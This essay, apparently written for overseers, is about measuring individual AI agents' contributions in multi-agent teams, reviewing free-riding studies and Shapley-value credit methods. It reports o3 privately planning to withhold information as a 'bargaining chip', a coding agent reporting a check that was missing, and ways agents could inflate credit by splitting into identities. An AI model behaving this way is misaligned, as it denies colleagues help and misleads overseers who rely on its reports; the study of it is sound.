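The agent earns credit only if it queries in all four versions and each of the four values is above zero. CREDIT first separately improves the instructions for querying, warning and using warnings, and then improves them all together. Muse and Opus ended up querying and succeeding in every test game, whatever the pattern. A smaller model, OLMo-7B, succeeded in 42% of games under CREDIT, compared with 3% under plain GEPA.

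The contribution credit itself did less than its name suggests. If both agents query, the team scores 0.55. If one of them answers its own question instead and the uninformed partner happens to guess right, the team scores 0.775. The lowest value is then negative, and the credit is zero. All three of Opus's final sets of instructions passed with zero credit, because doing the other steps correctly was enough to pass. CREDIT restored effort, but Opus also kept querying in the version of the game where the most valuable option was always safe and its queries added nothing.

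It also requires the overseer to be able to replay the run and to know and control the hidden facts. This is easy in a game, but an overseer who already knew which statistics in a report were invented would have little need for a checker.

### Keeping tokens and keeping information

Economists usually study free-riding with a public-goods game, in which players decide how much of their money to put into a shared pot. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven agents play fifteen rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens per round, and the experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally. If every agent contributes everything, each gets back 32 tokens. But with all seven in one group, each token contributed returns only 0.23 tokens to the agent that contributed it. Agents could also join a group whose members could reward or punish one another.

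Three reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, often free-rode, defined as contributing 5 tokens or fewer. o1-mini did so in 69% of its decisions, o1-preview in 51%, and o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting in 30%. Four conventional models never free-rode. Llama-3.3-70B contributed the most, averaging 18.7 tokens, close to the 18.3 that people averaged in an earlier experiment. In one explanation, o1-mini called free-riding the "optimal strategy to maximize personal gain in this setting".

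The paper's title attributes low contributions to reasoning, but o3-mini's average contribution rose with its reasoning setting, from 9.3 tokens at low to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. The high setting and o1-preview had only one run each, and all the models date from 2024 or early 2025. The prompts gave the agents no goal, so an agent that kept its tokens was not disobeying an instruction.

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) told agents to maximise the group's revenue and made sure they lost nothing by helping each other. Ten agents running on the same model each held some of 100 pieces of information and needed pieces from the others to finish their tasks. They could request and send pieces without penalty, and a sender kept its own copy. In twenty rounds, a simple program completed about 204 tasks by always requesting pieces, sending them and submitting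 its work. Agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% as many, and those running on o3 completed 17%.

Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time to distinguish unwillingness from inability. The percentages are shares of the simple program's output.

| Model | Agents ask and send | Program asks, agents send | Agents ask, program sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
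| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash sent information readily but was bad at asking for it or submitting finished work, so its failures came from inability. By contrast, o3 did almost everything well except send information, which suggests that it withheld information deliberately. Its written reasoning supports this, since 39% of its private thoughts contained explicit plans to withhold information or bargain with it. It described one piece as "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no trading.

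The o3-mini row shows why the table should not be read too literally. When these agents made their own requests, they answered 95% of the requests they received and produced half of the possible output. When a program made the requests for them, output fell by two thirds. Taking work off an agent should not make it less willing to help, so the automatic requests probably changed the situation in some other way, perhaps by overwhelming the agents.

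The case against o3 is stronger because a small reward changed its behavior. A bonus of $1,000 for each piece sent, a tenth of what a task earned, nearly tripled its output. But spelling out the best procedure, with no bonus, also raised its output by 83%, so some of the withholding came from o3 not fully understanding what the instruction to cooperate required. None of it was free-riding in the strict sense, because sending cost nothing and withholding saved no effort.

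### Agreeing with colleagues who are wrong

Most of the results in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Shehata and Li, 2026) look like conformity, though Shehata and Li call them "cognitive loafing". Three models had to trace an identifier through a chain of three facts in a system log, with a wrong identifier suggested in the prompt. In some conditions, Shehata and Li also told the model that a team of named AI auditors would check its answer and, if there were two or more, that they had all agreed on the wrong identifier. No auditors actually ran, so the experiment simulated social pressure and did not study a working team. Across 22,500 runs, Shehata and Li varied the auditors' number, names and order.

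GPT-5.4 always found the right identifier when it had no auditors and the surrounding text came from software problems. With two auditors who agreed on the wrong identifier, its accuracy fell to 23%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell to 59% at worst, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's did not change.

A single auditor with no stated opinion changed accuracy by at most 4 percentage points in eight of the nine combinations of model and text, although an auditor's presence alone should have lowered accuracy if the models were leaving the work to others. The exception was GPT-5.4 on chat transcripts, where accuracy dropped from 98% to 25%. This is the only result that could be a true bystander effect. Larger groups of auditors did not generally lower accuracy further. On the software texts, for example, GPT-5.4's accuracy recovered to 37% with five auditors.

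Its reasoning on those texts also showed that the agent had done much of the work. With two auditors, the reasoning scored 0.68 out of 1 for citing the necessary facts, even though only 23% of the answers were right. This measure is useless on another set of texts, because GPT-5.4 hardly wrote down its reasoning there and scored about 0.21 while getting every answer right. Where the measure works, it suggests that the agent did much of the checking but then failed to stand by the result. Rewarding such an agent for checking harder would not help much.

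### Coding agents that get in each other's way

Failed coordination can also look like laziness. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of coding agents 652 tasks based on real open-source software. Each agent had to add one feature in its own copy of the code, and the two could send each other messages. A program then merged their work and tested both features. Pairs running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 25% of tasks. A single agent building both features succeeded about twice as often, so lack of coding skill cannot explain the pairs' lower success rate.

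In a smaller test with 46 tasks, success fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four. The agents were busy, and spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, but an overseer who saw only the scores might well suspect them of holding back effort, as Latané's students did. Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs and attributed 42% to an agent acting as if its partner's announced work did not exist, and another 26% to poor communication, such as leaving a direct question unanswered.

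Some agents even did too much. In an example from Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), one agent warned its partner that adding a whole section of code would cause a conflict. The partner acknowledged the warning but added it anyway, overwriting the first agent's code.

Messages reduced conflicts between edits, especially when an agent began with a plan. Those runs had conflicts 29% of the time, compared with 52% for the rest. But the messages did not significantly raise the success rate, because agents would agree on who should edit which lines but not on what the code should do.

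Some of the remaining 32% of failures, in which agents did not keep their promises or gave their partners no way to check them, could be free-riding. One agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported doing so, but the check was missing from the merged program. The agent may have skipped the work, made a mistake or lost the code in the merge, and the category covers all of these. The models are more than a year old, and newer ones may coordinate better.

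### From games to ordinary work

The agents in these experiments had different goals, which affects what their behavior means. In Malenfant's payoff test, the agents were instructed to pursue their own reward, so Sol and Nemotron were following instructions when they let their partner down. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues set no goal. Yadav and colleagues asked for the highest group revenue, so withholding went against the instructions only in their study. That makes o3's bargaining the best evidence of unwillingness in these studies, although o3 is now an old model and would have lost nothing by helping.

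The stated payoffs in these games are another reason for caution. In ordinary work, nobody tells a checker that opening a source will reduce its payoff by 0.10. A deployed agent will try to save tokens only if its training or instructions lead it to. A model trained on economics texts may also recognise a public-goods game and give the textbook answer, which is weak evidence of how many sources it would open when checking a report. The games could also miss a real problem. If training penalises long runs, an agent may learn to cut its work short even if no prompt mentions a penalty.

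None of these studies observed a deployed team, and the one closest to real work, *CooperBench*, did not measure effort separately. The studies show that some models will withhold help under certain payoffs or prompts, but an overseer cannot infer from the results how often agents do so in everyday work.

A version of Latané's headphone experiment would come closer. A developer could give a checker the same report many times, sometimes saying it is the only checker and sometimes saying two others will also check the report, without revealing the others' opinions. The checker would have nobody to coordinate with and no opinion to copy, and its solo runs would show what it can do. If it opened fewer sources when it believed others were checking, it would be leaving work to them. Shehata and Li's condition with one silent auditor is similar, but they measured whether the answer was right, not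 how much work went into it. The overseer needs the full trace to count the sources.

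## Marginal contribution and the Shapley value

A checker can open many sources and still add nothing to the report, so counting those sources measures effort rather than contribution. To measure contribution, the overseer can run the team without one member and see how far the score falls. That drop is the member's marginal contribution, and repeating the test for every member is called leave-one-out.

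Suppose the overseer could give the same assignment to every subset of the three-agent team. The writer alone, working from memory, scores 30. The researcher alone scores 20 for its raw notes, and the checker alone scores 0 because it has nothing to check.

| Team | Score |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 |
| Researcher | 20 |
| Writer | 30 |
| Checker | 0 |
| Researcher and writer | 70 |
| Researcher and checker | 20 |
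| Writer and checker | 40 |
| All three | 90 |

Leave-one-out compares the full team with each pair:

- researcher: 90 − 40 = 50
- writer: 90 − 20 = 70
- checker: 90 − 70 = 20

These add up to 140, although the report scored only 90. The excess comes from points that need more than one member. For example, the researcher's and writer's separate scores total 50, but together they score 70. The extra 20 disappears if either of them leaves, so leave-one-out credits the full 20 to each.

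The Shapley value divides such points instead of counting them twice. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953. His *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967) describes it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". The calculation adds members to an empty team one at a time and credits each with the change in score when it joins. Three members can join in six orders, and each member's Shapley value is its average credit over all six.

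| Order of joining | Researcher | Writer | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher, writer, checker | 20 | 50 | 20 |
| Researcher, checker, writer | 20 | 70 | 0 |
| Writer, researcher, checker | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Writer, checker, researcher | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| Checker, researcher, writer | 20 | 70 | 0 |
| Checker, writer, researcher | 50 | 40 | 0 |
| Average | 33.3 | 48.3 | 8.3 |

Every row adds up to 90, so the averages do too. The order of joining is unrelated to the order of work. In a row where the checker joins first, the overseer is just comparing a team of the checker alone with no team.

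For a team of n members, the formula for member i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every team S that does not include i, |S| is the number of members in S, and v(S) is that team's score. The fraction is the share of joining orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The researcher's Shapley value is 20/3 + 40/6 + 20/6 + 50/3 = 33.3. The last term is the researcher's leave-one-out score with a weight of 1/n. Feng, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2026) use this link in *Compositional RL* to justify leave-one-out as an approximation of the Shapley value that takes less computation.

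### Four conditions for a fair division

Shapley proved that his value is the only rule that meets four conditions, which Basteck and Huettner (2023), in *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value*, set out:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the full team's score.
- Symmetry: two members who would add the same amount to every team get the same share.
- Null player: a member who adds nothing to any team gets nothing.
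- Additivity: if the score is the sum of two others, such as one for coverage and one for accuracy, a member's share of the total is the sum of its shares of each.

Leave-one-out fails only the first condition. Giving everybody 30 points fails only the third, because a member who added nothing would still be paid.

Basteck and Huettner acknowledge that additivity is harder to defend as fair than the other three, but they show that two conditions about manipulation can replace it. Under the Shapley value, a group cannot raise its combined share by lowering its own joint score, or by shifting credit among its members while everyone else's contributions stay the same. The researcher and the writer therefore gain nothing as a pair by pretending that one of them did the other's work, as long as the false claim doesn't change how useful the checker appears to be.

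### Redundant, dependent and harmful members

If the team has a second checker identical to the first, either one alone raises the score from 70 to 90. Removing one leaves the score unchanged, so leave-one-out gives each checker zero. An overseer who dismissed both on that basis would lose 20 points. The Shapley value gives each checker 2.5, because each joins before the other in half of all orders.

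In a purer case from Jiang and colleagues, three agents all supply the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Leave-one-out gives each agent nothing, while the Shapley value gives each 4.67. The Shapley value thus splits credit among duplicates, but *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for training teams of agents, claims that duplicating a colleague's work earns almost nothing under it. That claim is true of leave-one-out.

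The opposite case is a team whose members are useless alone. If the researcher and the writer each score 0 separately and 90 together, solo tests give each agent 0, leave-one-out gives each 90, and the Shapley value gives each 45.

Solo tests also poorly predict how much real models contribute to a team. Feng and colleagues took five pools of three to eight language models and combined the models in twelve ways, including debate and sending each question to one model. On twelve datasets, they compared each model's solo score with its leave-one-out contribution. They found no significant relationship in 12 of the 15 combinations of pool and type of method, and a correlation of at most 0.29 in the other three.

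Some of that mismatch may come from leave-one-out itself. In a pool of similar, strong models, removing any one of them lowers the pool's performance only slightly because the others can answer the same questions, so even a strong model gets a low contribution score.

Leave-one-out has an advantage when a member does harm. Suppose the checker improves the writer's unresearched drafts, as before, but spoils well-researched ones by deleting correct passages, so that the full team scores 67 instead of 90. The pair without the checker still scores 70. Leave-one-out gives the checker −3, which is the number an overseer needs when deciding whether to keep it. The Shapley value gives it +0.7, because the 10 points it would have added to a writer working alone outweigh the harm it did to the actual team. The Shapley value can also be negative, but only when an agent does more harm than good on average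 across all the possible teams.

### Splitting one agent into two

A member can also raise its total Shapley value without doing more work, by splitting its work between two identities. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, study people who sell training data, but their main example applies to any team. Two members are both essential to a result worth 1, so each gets 1/2. If one of them splits its work between two identities, the result requires all three identities. Each identity gets 1/3, so the member with two identities gets 2/3.

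In general, if a result requires all n members and one of them splits into k identities, its share grows by a factor of

nk / (n + k − 1)

An agent in a team of three that splits into ten would raise its share from a third to five sixths.

An owner can also gain by copying an agent. Suppose either of two agents could produce the whole result alone, so each gets 1/2. If the owner of one enters a copy of it, the three interchangeable agents get 1/3 each, and that owner again receives 2/3. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) proves that copying never lowers a player's total Shapley value when each new member adds less to a larger team than to a smaller one.

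Without that condition, copying an agent can reduce the total credit it receives. The single checker in the worked example earned 8.3, but two identical checkers earned only 5 between them. Whichever copy joins first takes all the credit, and the first of two copies tends to join earlier than a single checker would. A checker that joins early often does so before the writer, when there is nothing to improve.

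Burnat and Davidson prove that no rule can give every declared identity its exact Shapley value and also make it unprofitable for a member to split into several identities. They instead group identities that seem to belong together and treat each group as one member. In tests with duplicated and nearly duplicated data, cheating earned 1.74 times the honest payment under the ordinary Shapley value and 0.96 times after grouping. Grouping works here because copies resemble each other. If a member divides a job between two identities, the two halves may not look alike, and the overseer then needs other evidence, such as account records.

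A developer who launched all the agents has that evidence, but a marketplace that hires agents from several companies may not. The marketplace also can't count on profitable splits being too hard for a cheat to calculate. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (2014) reports that they are hard to compute in theory but easy to find in practice when voting weights are moderately large.

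The same distortion can arise without any cheating. If a developer replaces the researcher with a searcher and a note-taker that are useless without each other, the share credited to research rises from 33.3 to 38.3 of the 90 points, even though the work and the report are unchanged. An overseer therefore has to decide what counts as one member before comparing shares, and keep to that decision.

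### One known score out of eight

The worked example assumed that the overseer knew all eight scores. An overseer who sees only the joint output knows one of them, the 90. The score for an empty team is zero by convention, and the overseer has to get the other six from reruns or assumptions. The Shapley value takes these six scores as inputs, and many different sets of them are consistent with a 90 but lead to very different shares.

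Rerunning a team without one of its agents requires a trace that can be replayed, or at least a working copy of the team. The overseer must also decide what takes the absent agent's place. Yang and colleagues suggest replaying the original run up to the absent agent's first turn. From there the remaining agents write new messages, while the absent one sends either nothing or the output of a fixed substitute model. Sending nothing can bias the result, since the other agents may never have had to work around a silent teammate.

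Random variation increases the number of runs needed. If the same team's score typically varies by 10 points from run to run, the difference between two single runs varies by about 14, which is not much less than the checker's 20. Averaging 25 runs of each team reduces that variation to about 3. The table below leaves out these repeats.

| Members | Leave-one-out | Exact Shapley value | 100 random orders |
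|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 runs | 7 runs | at most 7 runs |
| 10 | 11 runs | 1,023 runs | at most 901 runs |
| 20 | 21 runs | 1,048,575 runs | at most 1,901 runs |

The group that solved the Navier–Stokes problem had 10,000 agents, so the number of possible teams has 3,011 digits. Even leave-one-out would mean repeating an 88-hour run 10,000 times.

The last column shows the usual shortcut, in which the overseer draws some joining orders at random, adds the members one by one in each order, and averages each member's changes in score. The changes in each order add up to the team's score, so the estimated shares do too. The error falls with the square root of the number of orders. In the worked example, the checker's credit varies between 0 and 20 across orders, and 100 random orders would typically put its average within about 1 point of the true 8.3. Sampling hardly helps a team of ten, for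 which 100 orders take almost as many runs as the exact calculation, but it saves more than 99% of the runs for a team of twenty.

Another shortcut relies on diminishing returns. Eslami (2026), in *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems*, proves that if every agent adds less to a larger team than to a smaller one, the gap between an agent's marginal contribution to any one team and its Shapley value can't exceed a limit that depends on how quickly its contribution falls as the team grows. The agent's Shapley value then lies between its leave-one-out score and its solo score.

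In the worked example, the members make one another more useful, so the bounds are reversed. The checker's Shapley value of 8.3 lies above its solo score of 0 and below its leave-one-out score of 20. Many real teams combine both patterns, as does the team with two checkers that need a writer but not each other. In such teams, neither pair of bounds is guaranteed to hold.

If an overseer's teams change from task to task, the overseer may get some of the missing scores without reruns, but those scores will come from different tasks.

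### Tracing content instead of rerunning the team

In July 2026, Jiang and colleagues published Semantic Cooperative Games, a method that estimates Shapley values from a single finished run. It replaces the missing scores with an analysis of which content in the run supported which, in four steps:

1. An AI judge marks the final answer against a list of yes-or-no criteria, each with its own number of points. Every criterion that the answer meets becomes a starting point.
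2. An AI analyser traces each starting point back through the agents' messages to the content it came from, and continues until it reaches content with no earlier source. This produces a graph in which every link belongs to the agent that made it.
3. The method works out which sets of agents were enough to support each criterion and removes any agent that a set does not need.
4. It calculates the Shapley value as if a team scored a criterion's points exactly when it contained one of those sets.

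Jiang and colleagues illustrate this with a medical team of four. Agent A extracts the patient's details and symptoms from a record. Agent B uses them to diagnose a heart attack and to work out that the patient needs a reduced dose. Agent C reaches the same diagnosis directly from the record, and agent D writes the prescription. The diagnosis is worth 10 points and the prescription 20:

- diagnosis: (A and B) or C
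- prescription: A and B and D

The prescription needed A, B and D, so each gets 6.67 points. C earns the credit for the diagnosis unless A and B have both joined before it, which happens in a third of all orders. C therefore gets 6.67 points for the diagnosis, and A and B get 1.67 each. In total, A and B get 8.33 points each, and C and D get 6.67 each.

The main test used 50 medical questions and a team of three agents. For comparison, Jiang and colleagues calculated exact Shapley values by scoring all seven combinations of the agents' outputs, which took an average of 95.9 model calls per question. Their method needed one scoring pass and 13.7 calls, 85.7% fewer. They compared each method's ranking of the agents with the exact Shapley ranking, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.814 for their method, 0.575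 for leave-one-out, and 0.479 for an AI judge that estimated each agent's share. With four agents, their method used 93.3% fewer calls than the exact calculation, but its correlation fell to 0.665.

Jiang and colleagues used conditions that suited the method. They chose a team whose agents worked independently on separate parts of the question, so no agent could react to another's absence. They also dropped criteria on which the AI judge's verdict changed when it marked the same answer again.

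The method assumes that every relevant piece of content is either new or has an earlier source that the analyser can identify. To test this, Jiang and colleagues took 160 links from the graphs, removed the supposed source and ran the receiving agent again. In 149 cases the later content depended on the source as the graph predicted. The links the analyser finds are therefore mostly real, but the test didn't measure how many it misses. In one case, two agents both recognised a tropical skin disease. The criterion required it as a possible diagnosis, and the analyser gave no credit to the agent that had stated it as a definite one.

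Even a perfect graph would describe only the run that took place. If the writer in the three-agent team would have done its own research without the researcher, the researcher's marginal contribution is small, but the graph would still give the researcher full credit for every fact that came from its notes. The graph can also give checkers too little credit. In four further tests, Jiang and colleagues included an agent that only passed along other agents' work, and its share was zero each time. A checker that finds nothing to correct adds no content either, so it gets no credit however carefully it checked.

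The overseer also needs every agent's messages and a score that breaks down into separate criteria. This is less information than a replay requires, but much more than the joint output provides.

### Agents that bargain over their shares

When different companies own the agents in a team, the agents may have to agree among themselves how to divide the reward. In *Shapley-Coop*, Hua, Chen and colleagues (2025) designed a negotiation procedure for this. In their simplest game, one agent can pull a lever at a loss of 1, which lets a second agent leave a room and collect 10. Without an agreement, the first agent has no reason to pull the lever. The agents gain 9 together and nothing separately, so the Shapley value gives each 4.5. The second agent should therefore give the first 5.5, which covers the loss of 1 and leaves 4.5.

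Under Shapley-Coop, each agent first considers whether its planned action would help or hurt the others, and asks for or offers payment accordingly. After the task, each agent estimates its own contribution without rerunning the task with smaller teams, and the agents negotiate the final split. The formula Hua and colleagues give for this estimate uses an agent's marginal contribution to the full team in place of its contribution to every smaller team, so it reduces to leave-one-out. In the three-agent example, the agents' claims would total 140 points with only 90 to divide, and they would have to negotiate the claims down.

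The procedure worked well in a game where four heroes fight a monster. An attack earned a hero 2 points, while protecting or healing a colleague earned only 0.5. With ordinary negotiation the heroes rarely protected one another, but with Shapley-Coop they took turns. Their final shares were within 3 percentage points of a benchmark based on what each hero had done.

The results were less convincing in a simulated software company. On one project the chief technology officer, who wrote no code, and the programmer, who wrote 45 of the 52 lines, each received 25% of the reward. Hua and colleagues' benchmark put the officer's share at 5% to 12% and the programmer's at 31% to 47%. On another project the programmer argued, "Without me, no app exists." Any other indispensable member could use the same leave-one-out reasoning. When agents estimate their own contributions, the outcome depends partly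 on how well they argue.

### Fair shares, incentives and blame

A fair division of the team's score can give agents a poor incentive. Suppose one more search by the researcher would raise the full team's score from 90 to 96, but would help only if both the writer and the checker were there to use it. The researcher's leave-one-out score would rise by 6, but its Shapley value would rise by only 2, because the comparison with the full team has a weight of one third. If the search takes effort worth 3 points to the researcher, a researcher rewarded with its Shapley value will skip it, although the search would leave the team 3 points better off after counting that effort.

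Leave-one-out avoids this because the score without a member does not depend on how hard that member works. When a member improves the joint output, its own reward therefore rises by the same amount. The drawback is that the rewards can add up to more than the team has produced. Holmström's partnerships cannot pay out more than they produce, but a developer training AI agents can assign such rewards. Some training methods, including SHARP, nevertheless use Shapley-style credit.

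The two rules agree when contributions simply add up, because each member then receives exactly what it added. When members duplicate one another's work, the Shapley value can encourage too much effort. The second checker earned 2.5 points for work that did not change the report.

*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) analyses a different difficulty, which arises in assigning blame. It takes the gap between the team's result and the best result the team could have achieved, and calculates how much of that gap each agent, or group of agents, could have closed by acting better. Applying the Shapley formula to these amounts divides the whole gap among the agents, but an agent's share of the blame can then rise when that agent improves the team's result.

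Suppose a researcher can write either detailed notes or a simple summary. A careful writer would turn the detailed notes into a report scoring 100, but the team's writer is careless and would score only 50 with them. With the summary, either writer would produce a report scoring 60. If the researcher writes detailed notes, the report falls 50 points short of the best possible score, and the Shapley value assigns 5 of those points to the researcher and 45 to the writer. If the researcher switches to the summary, the report's score improves to 60, but the researcher's blame rises from 5 to 20.

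This is partly reasonable, since the summary ruled out a score of 100 whatever the writer did. But a researcher that wants to avoid blame will keep sending notes that its colleague cannot use. Blaming each agent only for what it alone could have improved removes this problem, because the researcher's blame then falls from 10 to 0 when it switches. However, the total blame can be too high or too low. If either of two checkers could have caught an error, both get the full blame for it, and if only a joint change by several agents would have helped, nobody gets any. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a compromise that avoids both perverse incentives and excessive blame but leaves part of the gap unexplained.

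All of these rules require the overseer to know how well each agent could have acted, which even a replay does not directly show. Dividing the score of a failed run does not work either. If the run scores zero, the Shapley values add up to zero, and if every smaller version of the team would also have failed, each member's share is zero. Yang and colleagues therefore use the Shapley value only for successful runs, and for failures they look for the first error in the trace.

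## Estimating individuals by changing who works with whom

Computing the Shapley value requires scores for teams that mostly never ran. An overseer who repeatedly regroups the same agents into different teams collects some of these scores during ordinary work. Under the right conditions, the overseer can estimate what each agent adds from the scores and a list of who was in each team. This requires many joint outputs, but the overseer doesn't need to see the agents' messages or traces.

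Suppose agents A, B and C can each do any part of a job, and the overseer sends them out in pairs. A pair's score is the sum of what its two members add:

A + B = 10
A + C = 8
B + C = 6

Adding the three lines counts every agent twice, so the three agents are worth 24/2 = 12 together. Subtracting the 6 that B and C score without A leaves 6 for A. In the same way, B is worth 4 and C is worth 2.

If A and B had always worked together, the overseer would have only the first line, no matter how many jobs they did, and could not divide the 10 between them.

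### When the equations give the right answer

The arithmetic assumes that contributions add up, and its estimates can be badly wrong when they don't. In the three-agent team, the researcher and writer scored 70 as a pair, the researcher and checker 20, and the writer and checker 40. The same calculation gives the researcher 25, the writer 45 and the checker −5. An overseer who trusted these numbers would dismiss the checker, even though adding it to the other two raised the score from 70 to 90. Three equations of this kind always have a solution, so the overseer can't detect the mistake from the pair scores alone. Scoring the full team exposes it, because the three estimates add up to 65 rather than 90.

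The overseer also has to assign agents without regard to how hard the task is. Suppose A has a good reputation, so the overseer gives its teams harder tasks, which lower their scores by 4 points. The pairs now score 6, 4 and 6, and A's estimate falls from 6 to 2, the same as C's. Assigning agents at random or giving every team the same task prevents this bias.

Each agent must stay the same from one team to the next, and shared members must link the teams. If D, E and F also work in pairs but never with A, B or C, the overseer can compare the two groups only by assuming that their tasks were equally hard. If the second group's tasks were 4 points harder, D, E and F would each look 2 points worse than they are. Having A and D work together on one of the first group's tasks would reveal the difference.

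Overlap is not quite enough when agents have fixed roles. Suppose every team has one researcher and one writer:

| | Writer 1 | Writer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher 1 | 80 | 70 |
| Researcher 2 | 65 | ? |

Researcher 1 is 15 points better than researcher 2, and writer 1 is 10 points better than writer 2. But no number of researcher-writer pairs can show how much of researcher 1 and writer 1's score of 80 came from research and how much from writing, because adding 20 points to both researchers and subtracting 20 from both writers leaves every total unchanged. An overseer needs that split to divide a reward between a researcher and a writer, but not to choose between two researchers. Pairing researcher 2 with writer 2 would test the assumption that contributions add up, which predicts a score of 55.

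### People who improve the teams they join

Weidmann and Deming (2021), in *Team Players*, tried this approach on people. They first tested participants alone on three kinds of problem: finding the highest value of an unknown function, memorising words, images and stories, and recognising patterns in shapes. They then randomly assigned participants to teams of three, each with one higher, one middle and one lower scorer. Over two lab visits, each person worked in up to four teams. The final sample had 255 people and 343 teams.

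Weidmann and Deming predicted each team's score from its members' solo results, then looked for people whose teams kept beating the prediction. One round of teams would not have been enough, since a team may beat its prediction because of any of its members or because they happened to get on well. If someone's teams beat their predictions repeatedly, with different partners, that person is more likely to be the cause.

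Some people seemed to be better teammates than their test results suggested. A person one standard deviation higher on this measure raised the team's performance by 0.129 standard deviations, about 65% of the effect of individual skill at the task. When Weidmann and Deming simulated 5,000 other random allocations of people to teams, fewer than 3% produced an effect as large. Good teammates also did somewhat better on a test of recognising emotions from photographs of eyes, but their IQs were no higher than other people's.

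The 0.129 figure depends on the solo tests as well as the team scores. The estimate from team scores alone was 0.244, which combines skill at the task with being good to work with. An overseer who only wants to choose the next team can use the combined figure.

The study is better evidence that people differ than of who is best. Each person worked in four teams, so the individual ratings are noisy, as Weidmann and Deming acknowledge. They also checked whether the ratings predicted success on a new task, a code-breaking puzzle that 85 teams attempted. Teams with higher average ratings did better, but a difference that large would arise by chance about 18% of the time. The advantage was clearer for teams that included somebody with a very high rating.

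Scientists and inventors change partners without an experimenter assigning them. *Decoding Team and Individual Impact in Science and Invention* (Ahmadpoor and Jones, 2019) used 24 million research articles and 3.9 million US patents to estimate a citation score for each person, adjusted for their co-authors. A team's impact was typically close to the harmonic average of its members' scores, which is nearer to the weaker member's score. For scores of 10 and 40, the ordinary average is 25 but the harmonic average is 16. Simply adding up members' scores would therefore misjudge many research teams. The scientists and inventors also chose their own partners, usually of similar standing, so very unequal teams were rarer than under random assignment.

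When a team's score is not the sum of its members' contributions, an overseer can instead estimate how different types of members combine. Suppose two strong agents score 90 on average, a strong and a weak one 50, and two weak ones 40. Replacing a weak agent with a strong one then raises the average score by 40 points if the other member is strong, but by only 10 if the other member is weak. A single rating per agent cannot capture this difference. This method generally needs more runs, because the overseer also has to infer from the same scores which agents are strong.

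### Ratings in basketball

Basketball coaches substitute players throughout a game, which gives analysts many short stretches of play with different line-ups. The simplest statistic, plus-minus, is a team's scoring margin while a given player is on the court. *Possession-Level Player Impact in the Pre-Play-by-Play NBA Era* (2026) explains that plus-minus overrates players with strong teammates and underrates good players on weak teams.

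In 2004, Rosenbaum described a remedy called adjusted plus-minus. It gives every player an unknown rating and writes one equation for each stretch of play:

scoring margin = home players' ratings − away players' ratings + chance

A computer then finds the ratings that best fit all the stretches. The calculation is the same as for A, B and C, but it covers many more players and allows for luck.

Coaches do not choose line-ups at random, though, and some players nearly always appear together. *Hypergraph adjusted plus-minus* (2024) gives a small example with five players in line-ups of three. Player A always plays with player B, so the results cannot show which of them deserves more credit. In 2010, Sill proposed a version that has since become standard. It uses ridge regression, which penalises large ratings by choosing the ratings that minimise

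Σ (actual margin − predicted margin)² + λ × Σ (rating)²

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the scores show only that A and B are worth 10 together. With a small penalty, each gets a rating just under 5, because an equal split has a smaller sum of squares (5² + 5² = 50) than giving all 10 to one of them (10² + 0² = 100).

If two players always play together, ratings of 10 and 0 fit the match scores as well as 5 and 5. *Plus-Minus Player Ratings for Soccer* (2017) calls it intuitively correct to give such players identical ratings, but the equal split comes from the regression's penalty on large ratings. This could seriously mislead an overseer of AI agents, because a checker that approves everything without reading it would get the same rating as the excellent writer it always works with.

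Players who rarely appear are also hard to rate. *Dummy RAPM* (2026) counts how many such players each side has on the court and estimates one shared effect for them instead of separate ratings. An overseer could do the same for newly released models that have taken part in only a few runs. The shared rating would be more stable, but it couldn't be used to tell the new models apart.

### Finding one faulty member

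An overseer who only wants to find a single bad agent needs far fewer runs. In 1943, the economist Robert Dorfman proposed screening army recruits for syphilis by mixing their blood samples. If the mixture tested negative, one test cleared the whole group. Later versions of this idea, known as group testing, place each person's sample in a different combination of mixtures.

Suppose exactly one of eight interchangeable agents is faulty, and it ruins every job it takes part in. Three runs with four agents each are enough to identify it:

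| Run | Agents |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| 2 | 3, 4, 7, 8 |
| 3 | 2, 4, 6, 8 |

Every agent takes part in a different combination of runs. If only runs 1 and 3 fail, the faulty agent must be agent 6, the only one that took part in both of those runs but not in run 2. If all three succeed, it must be agent 1, which took part in none of them. Each extra run doubles the number of agents the overseer can cover, so 14 runs would be enough for 10,000 agents. The overseer needs to know only who took part in each run and whether it failed. However, half of the agents must be able to do the job without the other half.

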